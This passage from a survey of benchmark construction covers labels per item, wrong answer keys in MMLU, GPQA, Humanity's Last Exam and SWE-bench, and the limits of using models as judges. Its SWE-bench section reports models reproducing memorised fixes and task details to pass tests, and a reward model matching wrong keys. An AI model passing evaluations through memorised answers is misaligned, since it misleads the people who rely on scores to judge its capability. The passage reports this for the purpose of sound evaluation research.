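For total variation and Kullback–Leibler divergence, which both compare distributions, the designs with the fewest labels used 250 to 1,000 in total. For total variation, they used 40 to 240 labels per item. For Kullback–Leibler divergence, they used 100 to 500 per item on four of the datasets and 1 per item on JobsQ1. For a rule that counts the items on which one model comes closer to the human distribution than the other, they used 1 to 80 labels per item.

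These rules measure a distance, which can't be negative, so random variation in a handful of labels adds to every model's distance instead of cancelling out. This hides small real differences between models. Suppose that people rate items on a numerical scale, and a perfect model differs from them only through sampling noise, with a standard deviation of 1 for single ratings. Its average absolute error is 0.80. A worse model that is also off by 0.2 on every item has an average error of 0.81. If the builder averages 25 ratings per item, the noise shrinks to 0.2, and the two errors become 0.16 and 0.23. The same budget now covers only one twenty-fifth as many items, but the gap is still about four times larger relative to the noise.

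*How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (Homan, Korn and colleagues, 2026) studied rating scales by fitting a two-stage model to seven datasets. The model draws an average and a spread for each item, then draws individual ratings around that average. With a fixed budget of 2,500 ratings, results became more statistically significant as the number of ratings per item rose from a few towards 100, and the best number was below 500. Five to ten ratings per item were not enough for many common scoring rules. With 1,000 items, mean absolute error needed at least 25 ratings per item, or 25,000 in all, to reach significance.

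Counting wins was again different. Homan and colleagues explain that extra ratings seldom change who wins an item, so more items help more. If A's error on an item is 0.10 and B's is 0.12, A wins, and it still wins if another sample of raters moves its error to 0.11. Accuracy behaves similarly, since a sixth voter rarely overturns a clear majority. Homan and colleagues' data are also limited, because the two datasets they describe most fully had five raters per item. That is too few to show how the ratings on one item are distributed, so their simulation uses a bell curve cut off at the ends of the scale as an assumption.

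The small item counts in the total variation column don't justify building a benchmark that small. The cheapest design for JobsQ3 puts all its labels on a single tweet, and none of the five designs uses more than eight items. A single item can be enough in the simulator because model B is no better than model A on any item. Real models have different strengths. One may handle sarcasm better and the other slang, so the result of a six-comment test would depend heavily on which comments the builder happened to choose.

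The saving in labels is also modest on Toxicity. With one answer per person and per model, total variation only measures whether the answers match, so it gives the same result as accuracy and needs about 1,300 single labels, compared with between 500 and 1,000 labels for the many-label design. In the second table, total variation reaches 87% with 250 labels on each of ten items, one point better than single labels on 2,500 items.

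A builder who can see the models' probabilities has a cheaper option. As shown earlier, the squared difference between a model's probability and a single yes/no label is smallest on average for the model that predicts the crowd's shares best. If A reported the crowd's shares on Toxicity and B reported its noisy mixture, about 200 items with one label each would be enough to pass the same significance test. So even a builder who cares about the range of opinion doesn't need many labels per item to rank models. Finding out which items divide people, or scoring models with a measure such as total variation, still requires many labels per item, but not for reasons of statistical significance.

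### How the finding became "more than ten"

The abstracts of the August 2025 and March 2026 versions of *Forest vs Tree*, by Pandita and colleagues, both report that 1,000 labels or fewer were enough on every dataset for at least one scoring rule, and that the design needing the fewest labels almost always had more than ten per item. Both claims are true for the scoring rule that needed the fewest labels, usually total variation, but not for accuracy, the most common score on benchmarks.

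Korn and Welty make this distinction in their summary, but only after a heading stating that the standard three to five raters are not enough. Under their second finding, they explain that adding items helps more than adding raters if the goal is to match the majority vote. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks systematically ignore how humans disagree, Google study finds* (2026) puts "at least ten are needed" in its first key point and mentions the exception for majority votes in its third. Someone building an ordinary accuracy benchmark who read only the first point would buy ten times as many labels per item as worked best in the simulation for yes/no questions.

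A benchmark builder should also choose a scoring rule before considering how many labels it needs. Total variation may detect a difference between models with fewer labels than accuracy, but it measures a different kind of difference. In the earlier example with two comments, accuracy ranked models A and B equal, while total variation ranked A last. If the builder wants to know which model matches the majority more often, saving labels by using total variation doesn't help.

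### Real ratings instead of fitted ones

Pandita and colleagues list three limits of their simulator. It doesn't cover models that report probabilities, it uses only one way of making model B worse, and they have not validated its advice on newly collected data. Validation would have required several large sets of labels, which their laboratory could not afford. Other researchers have resampled existing human ratings, which avoids fitting a distribution but limits how many labels each item can have.

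*Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) is the closest to a direct test of rankings. It simulates pairs of studies using documents that have three ratings each. Studies that rated every document once were consistently more stable than studies that rated half as many documents twice. The comparison covers only one rating against two, but it doesn't depend on simulated models or invented noise.

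Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, resampled real ratings and, in some versions, kept track of who had given them. Their accuracy results seem at first to contradict the earlier ones. With 30% of model B's answers altered at random, the design that needed the fewest labels in total still used one label per item on Toxicity, but it used 40 on DICES and 100 on D3code, where the total came to 10,000 labels.

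This is weaker evidence against single labels than it seems. Pandita and colleagues also report recall, averaged across classes and weighted by class size. Recall averaged this way always equals accuracy, but the two sets of figures match on Toxicity and differ on D3code. There, recall reached significance with 5,000 single labels, half the budget that accuracy needed with 100 labels per item. At least one of these two figures must be affected by something other than the labels, such as how the program handles tied votes. On DICES, both measures favoured 40 labels when 30% of B's answers were altered, but recall favoured one label when only 20% were.

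The models also answer K times here, as in *Forest vs Tree*, so a larger K makes both model A's answer and the gold label more reliable. Dorner and Hardt's theorem assumes that each model has a fixed answer, which extra labels can't improve. The datasets also differ in the number of raters per item. Toxicity has five ratings per comment, so drawing 100 only repeats the same five. When Pandita and colleagues cut DICES from 123 raters to five, its results became similar to those for Toxicity.

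Their main finding, which is more useful to a benchmark builder, is that treating every label as independent makes the required budget look too small. An annotator usually labels many items, and a lenient one is lenient on all of them. In Toxicity, the same few people rated every comment in a batch of 20. When the resampling kept these batches together, the smallest budget that gave a significant result rose from 500 labels to 2,500 for accuracy, and from 500 to 1,000 for average absolute error. One label per item still needed the fewest labels for accuracy. A builder who collects single labels should therefore spread the work over many annotators, so that no one labels a large part of the test set.

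### When items cost money too

All these calculations count only the cost of labels and treat items as free. Comments copied from a website are nearly free, but somebody has to write exam questions, and a medical scan costs far more than labelling it. Dorner and Hardt name expensive items as an exception to their rule but don't say how expensive they have to be. For yes/no items and two models of similar accuracy, the value of a noisy item gives an approximate threshold.

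Let c be the cost of obtaining one item, measured in labels. If an item costs as much as five labels, c is 5. An item with K labels then costs c + K. Let M be the accuracy of the majority vote. An item whose label has accuracy M is worth about (2M − 1)² of a perfectly labelled one for ranking two models, so the information per unit of cost is about

(2M − 1)² / (c + K)

With one label, M is simply q. Three votes multiply 2q − 1 by 1 + 2q(1 − q), so they multiply the value of an item by

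r = (1 + 2q(1 − q))²

Three labels are better than one if r / (c + 3) is larger than 1 / (c + 1). Rearranging gives

c > (3 − r) / (r − 1)

At q = 0.8, r is 1.74 and the threshold is 1.26 / 0.74, or about 1.7. If an item costs more than 1.7 times as much as a label, three labels per item are better than one. Otherwise, one is better. The same method gives the threshold above which five labels are better than three.

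| Label accuracy q | Three labels beat one if an item costs more than | Five labels beat three if an item costs more than |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.7 labels | 0.8 labels |
| 0.7 | 1.0 | 1.9 |
| 0.8 | 1.7 | 5.1 |
| 0.9 | 4.1 | 21 |
| 0.95 | 9 | 77 |

Three labels per item are better than one only if an item costs more than a threshold, which is never below 0.6 times the cost of a label. Single labels are therefore the right choice for free items at any label accuracy above one half, in line with Dorner and Hardt. The threshold rises with annotator accuracy, and at a kappa of 0.8 (a label accuracy of nearly 95%) it is about 8.5 times the cost of a label. A builder with unreliable annotators has more reason to buy extra labels, though better instructions may raise label accuracy more cheaply.

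As mentioned earlier, Bowman and Dahl estimated that an item takes a minute to write and 45 seconds to label, which makes c about 1.3. At that value of c, single labels are better if q is above roughly 0.76. If an expert takes an hour to write an item and ten minutes to check it, c is 6. Three labels are then better than one for any q up to about 0.93, and at q = 0.8 five labels are slightly better than three.

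Choosing the wrong number of labels per item often makes little difference, however. With the two models at 80% and 85% accuracy, a label accuracy of 0.8, and items that cost as much as five labels each, a budget worth 900 labels covers 150 items with one label, 112 with three, or 90 with five. The better model scores higher about 75% of the time with one label per item and 78% with three or five. When items were free, the same budget covered 900 items with one label each, and the better model scored higher 95% of the time. Cheaper items would therefore help this builder far more than a better choice of labels per item.

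The formula assumes that annotators err independently and are equally accurate on every item, which is not true of real annotators. As shown earlier, extra labels help much less if annotators are always right on half of the items and right 60% of the time on the rest. Three labels per item then beat one only if obtaining an item costs more than about 11 labels, up from 1.7, provided the models disagree equally often on both kinds of item. A pilot sample in which several people label each item can show whether accuracy varies in this way. If the disagreements are concentrated on a few items, extra labels on the others are wasted.

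## Small expert-written tests for language models

The tests that companies quote when they release a new language model are mostly small and expensive, often with only a few hundred questions written by experts. By the item-cost calculation above, a second or third opinion on each question is therefore often worth paying for. The strongest models already answer most of the questions correctly. People also treat a model's score, apart from any ranking, as evidence that the model outperforms human experts or remains below some level of danger. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), for example, describes a coding test as one of the company's measures for a risk level in its safety policy. Label errors can make such claims false even when they don't change how models rank.

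### A perfect model that scores 95%

Suppose a test has 500 questions and 25 of its answer keys (gold labels) are wrong. A model that answers every question correctly scores 95%, and a model can score higher only by giving some of the same wrong answers as the key. If another model misses 10 of the questions with correct keys but matches 15 of the 25 wrong keys, it scores 96% and ranks above the perfect model, although it has answered at least 25 questions incorrectly. It may match the wrong keys because it saw the test during training, or because it learned from the same mistaken web pages as the person who wrote the key.

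The 25 wrong keys shrink the gaps between models' scores by only about a twentieth when those scores are well below the ceiling, because a model's answer seldom matches a wrong key. But the stronger a model is, the larger the share of its recorded failures that come from wrong keys. A model that is truly right on 98% of the 500 questions would be marked wrong on about 34, and 25 of those would be due to wrong keys, so someone studying its failures to learn what it can't do would mostly be looking at errors in the key.

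### How builders check expert questions

Experts in biology, physics and chemistry wrote GPQA's 448 four-way multiple-choice questions. Other experts in the same fields then answered them, as did skilled people from outside those fields, who could search the web and averaged more than 30 minutes per question. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), the outsiders got 34% right, compared with 25% for guessing. The experts got 65%, or 74% after adjusting for mistakes found afterwards.

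When an expert's answer differs from the key, the test's builder can't tell which is wrong. GPQA Diamond avoids this problem by keeping only the 198 questions on which both experts chose the key and most outsiders did not. In theory this filter is very strong. Suppose a tenth of the original keys were wrong, each expert was right 72% of the time, and their mistakes were spread evenly over the other options. Experts would then match the key about 65% of the time, as they did in GPQA. Both experts would choose the key 52% of the time when it was right, but less than 1% of the time when it was wrong. The filter would therefore cut the share of wrong keys from 10% to about 0.2%, or fewer than one of the 198 questions.

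Experts who rechecked the 198-question subset for *FindTheFlaws* (2025) marked seven questions as unreliable after disagreeing with the question writers. For several of these, one of the original experts had already expressed doubt. The new experts can also be wrong, so seven is not an exact count of wrong answer keys, but it is far more than independent mistakes would produce. People with the same training probably make some of the same mistakes.

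Diamond keeps only questions that both experts answered correctly, so the 65% is not a human score for Diamond, and a model that gets 80% there has not thereby outperformed the experts. The filter also removes more than half of the questions. Suppose two models would get 90% and 92% on either version if every key were correct. The better one would score higher about 76% of the time on 198 questions with correct keys, but about 84% of the time on all 448 with a tenth of the keys wrong, provided that the wrong keys matched neither model's answers. Dorner and Hardt's preference for more items therefore holds even here for ranking alone, but the smaller, cleaner set is better for measuring how much a model knows.

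In SWE-bench, the answer key is a set of software tests. A model receives the description of a real problem in an open-source project and edits the code, and the edit passes if it satisfies hidden tests written by the project's own developers. Some of those tests reject correct solutions. OpenAI had 93 developers examine 1,699 of the tasks, three to a task. Each rated from 0 to 3 how much necessary information the description left out and to what extent the tests would reject valid solutions. Because reviewers easily miss flaws, OpenAI discarded a task if any reviewer rated either problem 2 or more, instead of taking a majority vote. If each reviewer independently notices half of all flaws, this rule catches 87.5% of them, while a majority vote would catch only 50%. The rule also discards good tasks. If each reviewer independently objects to a tenth of them by mistake, 27% are lost.

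OpenAI discarded 68.3% of the tasks and selected 500 of the rest as SWE-bench Verified. GPT-4o, with the best openly available software around it, solved 33.2% of these, compared with 16% of the original test. Some of that increase could have come from easier tasks, but its success rate also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, so the bad tasks had made the model look less capable than it was. In a test meant to detect dangerous capabilities, underestimating a model is worse than overestimating it.

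In medicine, the difficulty is that experts disagree. For HealthBench, a test of how well models answer health questions, physicians judged whether a model's reply met a stated criterion. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed 60,896 of these judgments, covering 29,511 cases. Usually only two physicians judged a case, and they disagreed in 22.5% of cases. Since 77% of the judgments were favourable, this disagreement rate corresponds to a kappa of roughly 0.37.

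Harsh or lenient graders cause few of the disagreements. A physician's general leniency accounts for 2.4% of the variation in the labels, and removing the votes of the seven most extreme physicians lowered the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points. The criterion accounts for 15.8%. Borgohain and Mariathas attribute the remaining 81.8% to the individual case, but that share includes both real differences between replies and disagreement about the same reply. The odds of disagreement were two and a half times as high when a conversation lacked context or had ambiguous wording, while genuine medical uncertainty made no difference. Better-written cases would help a little, but missing context and ambiguous wording explain only about 3% of the variation.

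Borgohain and Mariathas also call physicians' disagreement a ceiling on performance, and note that GPT-4.1 agrees with physicians about as well as they agree with one another. Richie and colleagues' objection applies here too. If each case has a right answer and physicians err independently, a flawless grader would agree with each physician on about 87% of cases, well above GPT-4.1's rate.

### What audits found in three older tests

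MMLU has about 14,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, and for several years it was the standard test of a language model's general knowledge. Annotators rechecked 5,700 of the questions for *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024), which estimated that 6.49% of all the questions contain errors. A model that answered every question correctly would therefore score about 93.5%. The errors were concentrated in certain subjects, including virology, where 57% of the questions were faulty, and logical fallacies, where 26% were. Correcting the errors changed how the models ranked in several subjects.

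The largest change in a ranking comes from GSM8K, a test of school arithmetic problems on which strong models all score near the top. In *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025), DeepSeek-R1 moved from third-last to second after the test was revised. The paper gives the share of invalid questions as about 5% in one place and as 88 of 997 (about 9%) in another. Either share is enough to decide the order of models that fail on only a few percent of the questions.

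Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard questions in many fields, needed far more repair. For *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) had outside experts judge each question, its answer and its worked solution. They also ran several strong models on each question eight times, and their own experts made the final decision. They could certify only 668 questions unchanged. Two teams of experts independently proposed repairs for the faulty ones, and 1,143 questions passed a second check after revision. The other 689 remain uncertain because experts disagreed or the team lacked the knowledge to settle them.

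Eight leading models scored 7 to 10 points higher on the revised test, and 30 to 40 points higher on the questions whose wording or answer had been wrong. If every model gained 7 to 10 points overall, any two models more than three points apart would have kept their order, so the corrections mostly affected the scores rather than the ranking, though people quote the scores. Some of the gain may also come from how the test was revised. Models helped to find the faults and draft repairs, and a reviewer may be inclined to accept an answer that several models share over a doubtful answer key.

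All such audits have a related bias when they look mainly at questions that strong models get wrong. They miss wrong keys that match the models' answers, so corrections can raise those models' scores but rarely lower them. *From Small to Large* (2026) partly guards against this in an audit of medical questions. Claude Opus 5.5 judged 612 keys without knowing how any model had answered. The sample consisted of 445 questions on which the four leading models disagreed, 107 that all twelve models had missed, and 60 that all had solved. A second reviewer, instructed to defend the published key, still rejected 125 of the 136 keys that Claude had flagged.

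Of the 445 questions that separate the leading models, 60 remained flagged. Four of these had a wrong key, two had an outdated key, 15 had another equally defensible option, and 39 were ambiguous or flawed. So roughly one in seven of the questions that decide the top rankings has no secure answer, and correcting keys would fix few of them. Among the 94 questions where at least eight models had agreed on the same supposedly wrong answer, 59 remained flagged. Because the audit relies on models throughout, it could not distinguish a misconception common to all of them from a bad key. The researchers have released the flagged questions for clinicians to review.

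### Two coding tests that OpenAI abandoned

Three people reviewed each task in SWE-bench Verified, and Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, cited this as a main reason for its estimate that only 5% to 10% of the tasks were flawed. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) later reported serious flaws in 59.4% of 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers had reviewed each of the 138. The 82 flawed tasks put the share for the whole test at 16% or more, above Epoch AI's estimate.

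In 49 of the tasks, the tests required details that the description didn't specify, such as the name of a new function. In another 26, they checked for features that the description never mentioned. If reviewers overlooked flaws independently, these numbers would mean that each of the three original reviewers noticed at most about 60% of the flaws. More likely, some flaws were hard for anyone to see until strong models had tried the tasks and failed. If so, a fourth reviewer in 2024 would have added little.

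OpenAI later audited SWE-Bench Pro, the test it had recommended as a replacement. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. Five engineers reviewed each one. In a separate review, AI agents examined the same tasks and a researcher made the final decision. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* gives the counts from both reviews.

| | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-Bench Pro (public part) |
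|---|---|---|
| Tasks in the test | 500 | 731 |
| Tasks that engineers reviewed | 138 | 286 |
| Engineers per task | at least 6 | 5 |
| Broken tasks | 82 | 249 (200 according to the agents' review) |
| Share of tasks not found broken | 83.6% | 65.9% (72.6%) |
| Best score reported | 80.9% | 80.3% |

The best score on SWE-Bench Pro is 80.3%, well above the share of tasks that reviewers judged sound. A model with that score has passed about 587 of the 731 tasks, so it must have passed at least 56 to 105 broken ones, depending on which review is used. Some broken tasks have lenient tests that accept incomplete work. The engineers chose this as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks and the agents in 4.1%, which could explain at most 69 and 30 of the passes, respectively. Both numbers are too low, so models must also be passing tasks whose requirements they had to guess or remember.

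There is direct evidence that models have memorised parts of SWE-bench Verified. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from the description, which added 6.2 points to its score. In one of them, the tests required a parameter that the description did not ask for, and GPT-5.2 recalled in its written reasoning when that parameter had been added to the software. Every leading model that OpenAI tested could reproduce the original fix, or specific details of the task description, for at least some tasks. The best score had risen by six points in the six months before OpenAI's audit. Memorised answers could account for a rise of that size, but OpenAI did not measure how much of it they caused.

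OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026 and later retracted its recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro. It now wants experienced developers to write new tests for benchmarking, because the tests in open-source projects were written to check one particular change, not to accept every valid solution. Neither audit reports how the models would rank on the sound tasks alone.

### Finding wrong keys in models' answers

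Experts can't recheck every question in every benchmark, so researchers have looked for statistical signs of a wrong answer key. Researchers usually sum up a model in one overall score. Truong and colleagues reason that if this score captures a model's ability, models with higher scores should also do better on each question. Their method flags questions that strong models miss and weak models get right. Across nine benchmarks, experts confirmed flaws in up to 84% of the flagged questions.

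Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, use a more detailed version of the idea. Item response theory comes from educational testing, where it estimates pupils' ability and the difficulty of questions together. The chance that a model matches the key on a question is

c + (d − c) / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the model's ability, b the question's difficulty, and a how sharply the question separates strong from weak models. The chance starts near c for very weak models, who may guess correctly, and approaches d for very strong ones. On a hard question with a sound key, d is close to 1, because a good enough model will get it right. On a question with a wrong key, stronger models increasingly agree on the true answer and match the key less often, which pulls d towards 0.

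Land and Bikel first estimated the abilities of 114 models from about 16,300 questions on which the results followed the usual order. They then fitted two curves to each question, one with d fixed at 1 and one with d fixed at 0, and flagged the question if the second fitted better. The seven benchmarks they checked test factual knowledge, mathematics, or the ability to pick the better of several replies. The method flagged 874 of 19,164 questions. Among the 200 with the strongest signal, 95% of those that had a definite right answer were mislabelled. Of all the flagged questions, 81% were mislabelled or had no single right answer, compared with 3% of the rest.

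GPT-5.4 supplied the verdicts behind these percentages by weighing the arguments of several strong models, so they measure agreement among models as much as truth. The pattern can also occur when the key is correct. On a difficult question, weak models may guess at random while strong ones all choose the same plausible wrong answer, and the responses look the same as they would with a bad key. Land and Bikel therefore treat a flag as a reason for a person to check the question. Ranking questions by how often the ten best models reject the key works nearly as well for this purpose, and gave 91.5% in the top 200.

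Most of the mislabelling came from mechanical rules. RM-Bench, for example, used a GPT-4o reply as the better one and made the worse one by adding factual errors to a copy. It also varied the style, so a terse reply labelled better could actually be worse than a detailed one with a small flaw. In another set, the answer key marked as better a reply saying that women are expected to take the lead in Japanese business meetings. A rule or an automatic judge had produced these labels, so there was no human vote for additional annotators to change.

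Other questions had no single best answer because two options were equivalent or the answer depended on a convention. Land and Bikel point out that such questions do little harm in training data, where the noise averages out over many examples, but in a test each label counts as correct.

Errors also pass from one benchmark to another, because builders often make a new benchmark from an old one and copy its answer keys without checking them. The knowledge section of JudgeBench takes its answers from MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, and 14 of the section's 102 questions were flagged. Reasoning errors from GSM8K also reappear in later benchmarks, sometimes in many generated variants of the same problem. If two benchmarks share a source, models may rank in the same order on both because both contain the same mistakes, so the matching order is weaker evidence that the ranking is right.

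GPQA Diamond did well by comparison, with six of the 165 questions in the analysis (4%) flagged. Experts disputed a similar share for *FindTheFlaws*, although the two methods may not have picked the same questions.

Land and Bikel also found a reward model that behaves like the model in the ceiling example. Reward models are trained to score other models' replies, usually so that developers can use the scores in training. On the questions where the key seemed wrong, Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B agreed with the key 78% of the time, against 38% for its peers. Its developers trained it on 40 million comparisons from public collections. These may overlap with the benchmarks, or the developers may have tuned the model too closely to public benchmarks. Land and Bikel can't tell which, because the training data are not public.

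### Second labels from a model

A language model can write an answer key or grade answers for a tiny fraction of an expert's fee, but without correction for its errors, the best model under test can get the lowest score. This happens when the model's answers serve as the key and every model under test gets right everything it does, plus some more. Each additional correct answer then contradicts the key. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves this and shows it on MMLU. Using GPT-4's answers, 84% of them correct, as the key reversed the ranking of Claude Sonnet and hypothetical models that improved on it.

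A small sample of human labels can remove a judge's bias. Suppose a judge approves 88% of a model's 10,000 answers. On 400 other answers that experts have also graded, the judge approves 87% and the experts approve 84%. The judge's approval rate is three points too high, so the corrected score is 85%. If the judge's verdicts don't follow the experts' closely, this correction can add more noise than it removes, so statisticians weight the judge's verdicts according to how closely they do.

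The benefit has a limit that no number of extra judgments can lift. With the best weight, the human labels are worth at most

1 / (1 − ρ²)

times their number, where ρ is the correlation between the experts' verdicts and the judge's. Dorner and colleagues prove that no other unbiased method does better with right-or-wrong verdicts and randomly chosen samples. They also prove that ρ² is at most one half when the judge agrees with the experts no more often than the tested model is right. The human labels are then worth at most twice their number.

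For example, if a model is right 90% of the time and a judge agrees with the experts on 90% of the model's answers, the judge's value depends on which answers it misjudges.

| The judge's mistakes | ρ² | What 400 human labels are worth |
|---|---|---|
| Rejects right answers only | 0.44 | 720 |
| Rejects right answers and accepts wrong ones equally often | 0.20 | 498 |
| Accepts wrong answers only | 0 | 400 |

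Even in the best case, half of the answers that the judge rejects are right. In the worst case, the judge approves every answer, which gives 90% agreement but doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. High agreement with experts is therefore poor evidence that a judge is useful. As the tested model's accuracy approaches 100%, the best case approaches a factor of two.

In experiments with MMLU and with MT-Bench, which compares chatbots' replies, the factor was usually well below two. With plain right-or-wrong verdicts, it passed two only when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Letting the judge express uncertainty helped somewhat but did not change the limit at the frontier. The main way around the limit is to use a judge better than the tested model. A judge that makes half as many mistakes as the tested model raises the limit to four. A weak judge can also be very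 useful when answers are much easier to check than to produce.

Dorner and colleagues' proof also applies to human judges. If the majority vote of a crowd of workers is less accurate than the model under test, the crowd's labels can at most double the value of the experts' labels, however many votes each question gets. This is a large change from 2008, when Snow and colleagues found that a few anonymous workers could match an expert.

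Work from 2026 mostly refines the correction. The formula given earlier for random label errors is a simple case of a classical method that estimates how often a judge errs in each direction. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that subtracting the judge's average error on a sample is more precise than the classical method. It also proves that, for yes/no labels, the best-weighted version of this subtraction is as precise as any method can be in large samples, so better statistics alone will not get a builder past the factor of two. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds the judge's error rates into the estimate of a model's score, and can let those rates vary between kinds of answers. Outside knowledge about a judge's errors could in principle give more than a doubling, since Dorner and colleagues' limit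 assumes none, but that knowledge would have to hold for each new model tested.

*Efficient Model Performance Evaluation Using a Combination of Expert and Crowd-sourced Labels* (Corbett-Davies, Nguyen and Weinsberg, 2026) fits a statistical model to a few expert labels and many crowd labels for yes/no tasks. The resulting estimates are less biased than those from crowd labels alone and less noisy than those from expert labels alone. Meta uses the method for models in its products. According to an earlier abstract of the paper, it cut labelling costs for one such model by 42% with no loss of precision. This makes a budget go about 1.7 times as far, which is useful but again less than double.

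Using many model judges can work better than keeping only the most accurate ones. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (Li, 2026) found this on four benchmarks where judges choose the better of two replies. After adjustment on a labelled half of the data, panels of 38 to 174 judges gave better probabilities than the best five. A judge that is reliably wrong is informative once you know to reverse its vote, so in theory one that is right 30% of the time is as informative as one that is right 70% of the time.

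But the labels for that adjustment come from the benchmarks themselves. Land and Bikel audited three of Li's four benchmarks, JudgeBench, RewardBench and RewardBench 2, and flagged about a tenth of the RewardBench 2 questions they examined. The full panel's average penalty on RewardBench 2, under a logarithmic score that penalizes misplaced confidence, was 0.006. Giving even odds on just 1% of the comparisons would have produced a higher average penalty. The panel must therefore have predicted most of the suspect labels with confidence, so its low penalty partly measures how well it learned the benchmark's mistakes.
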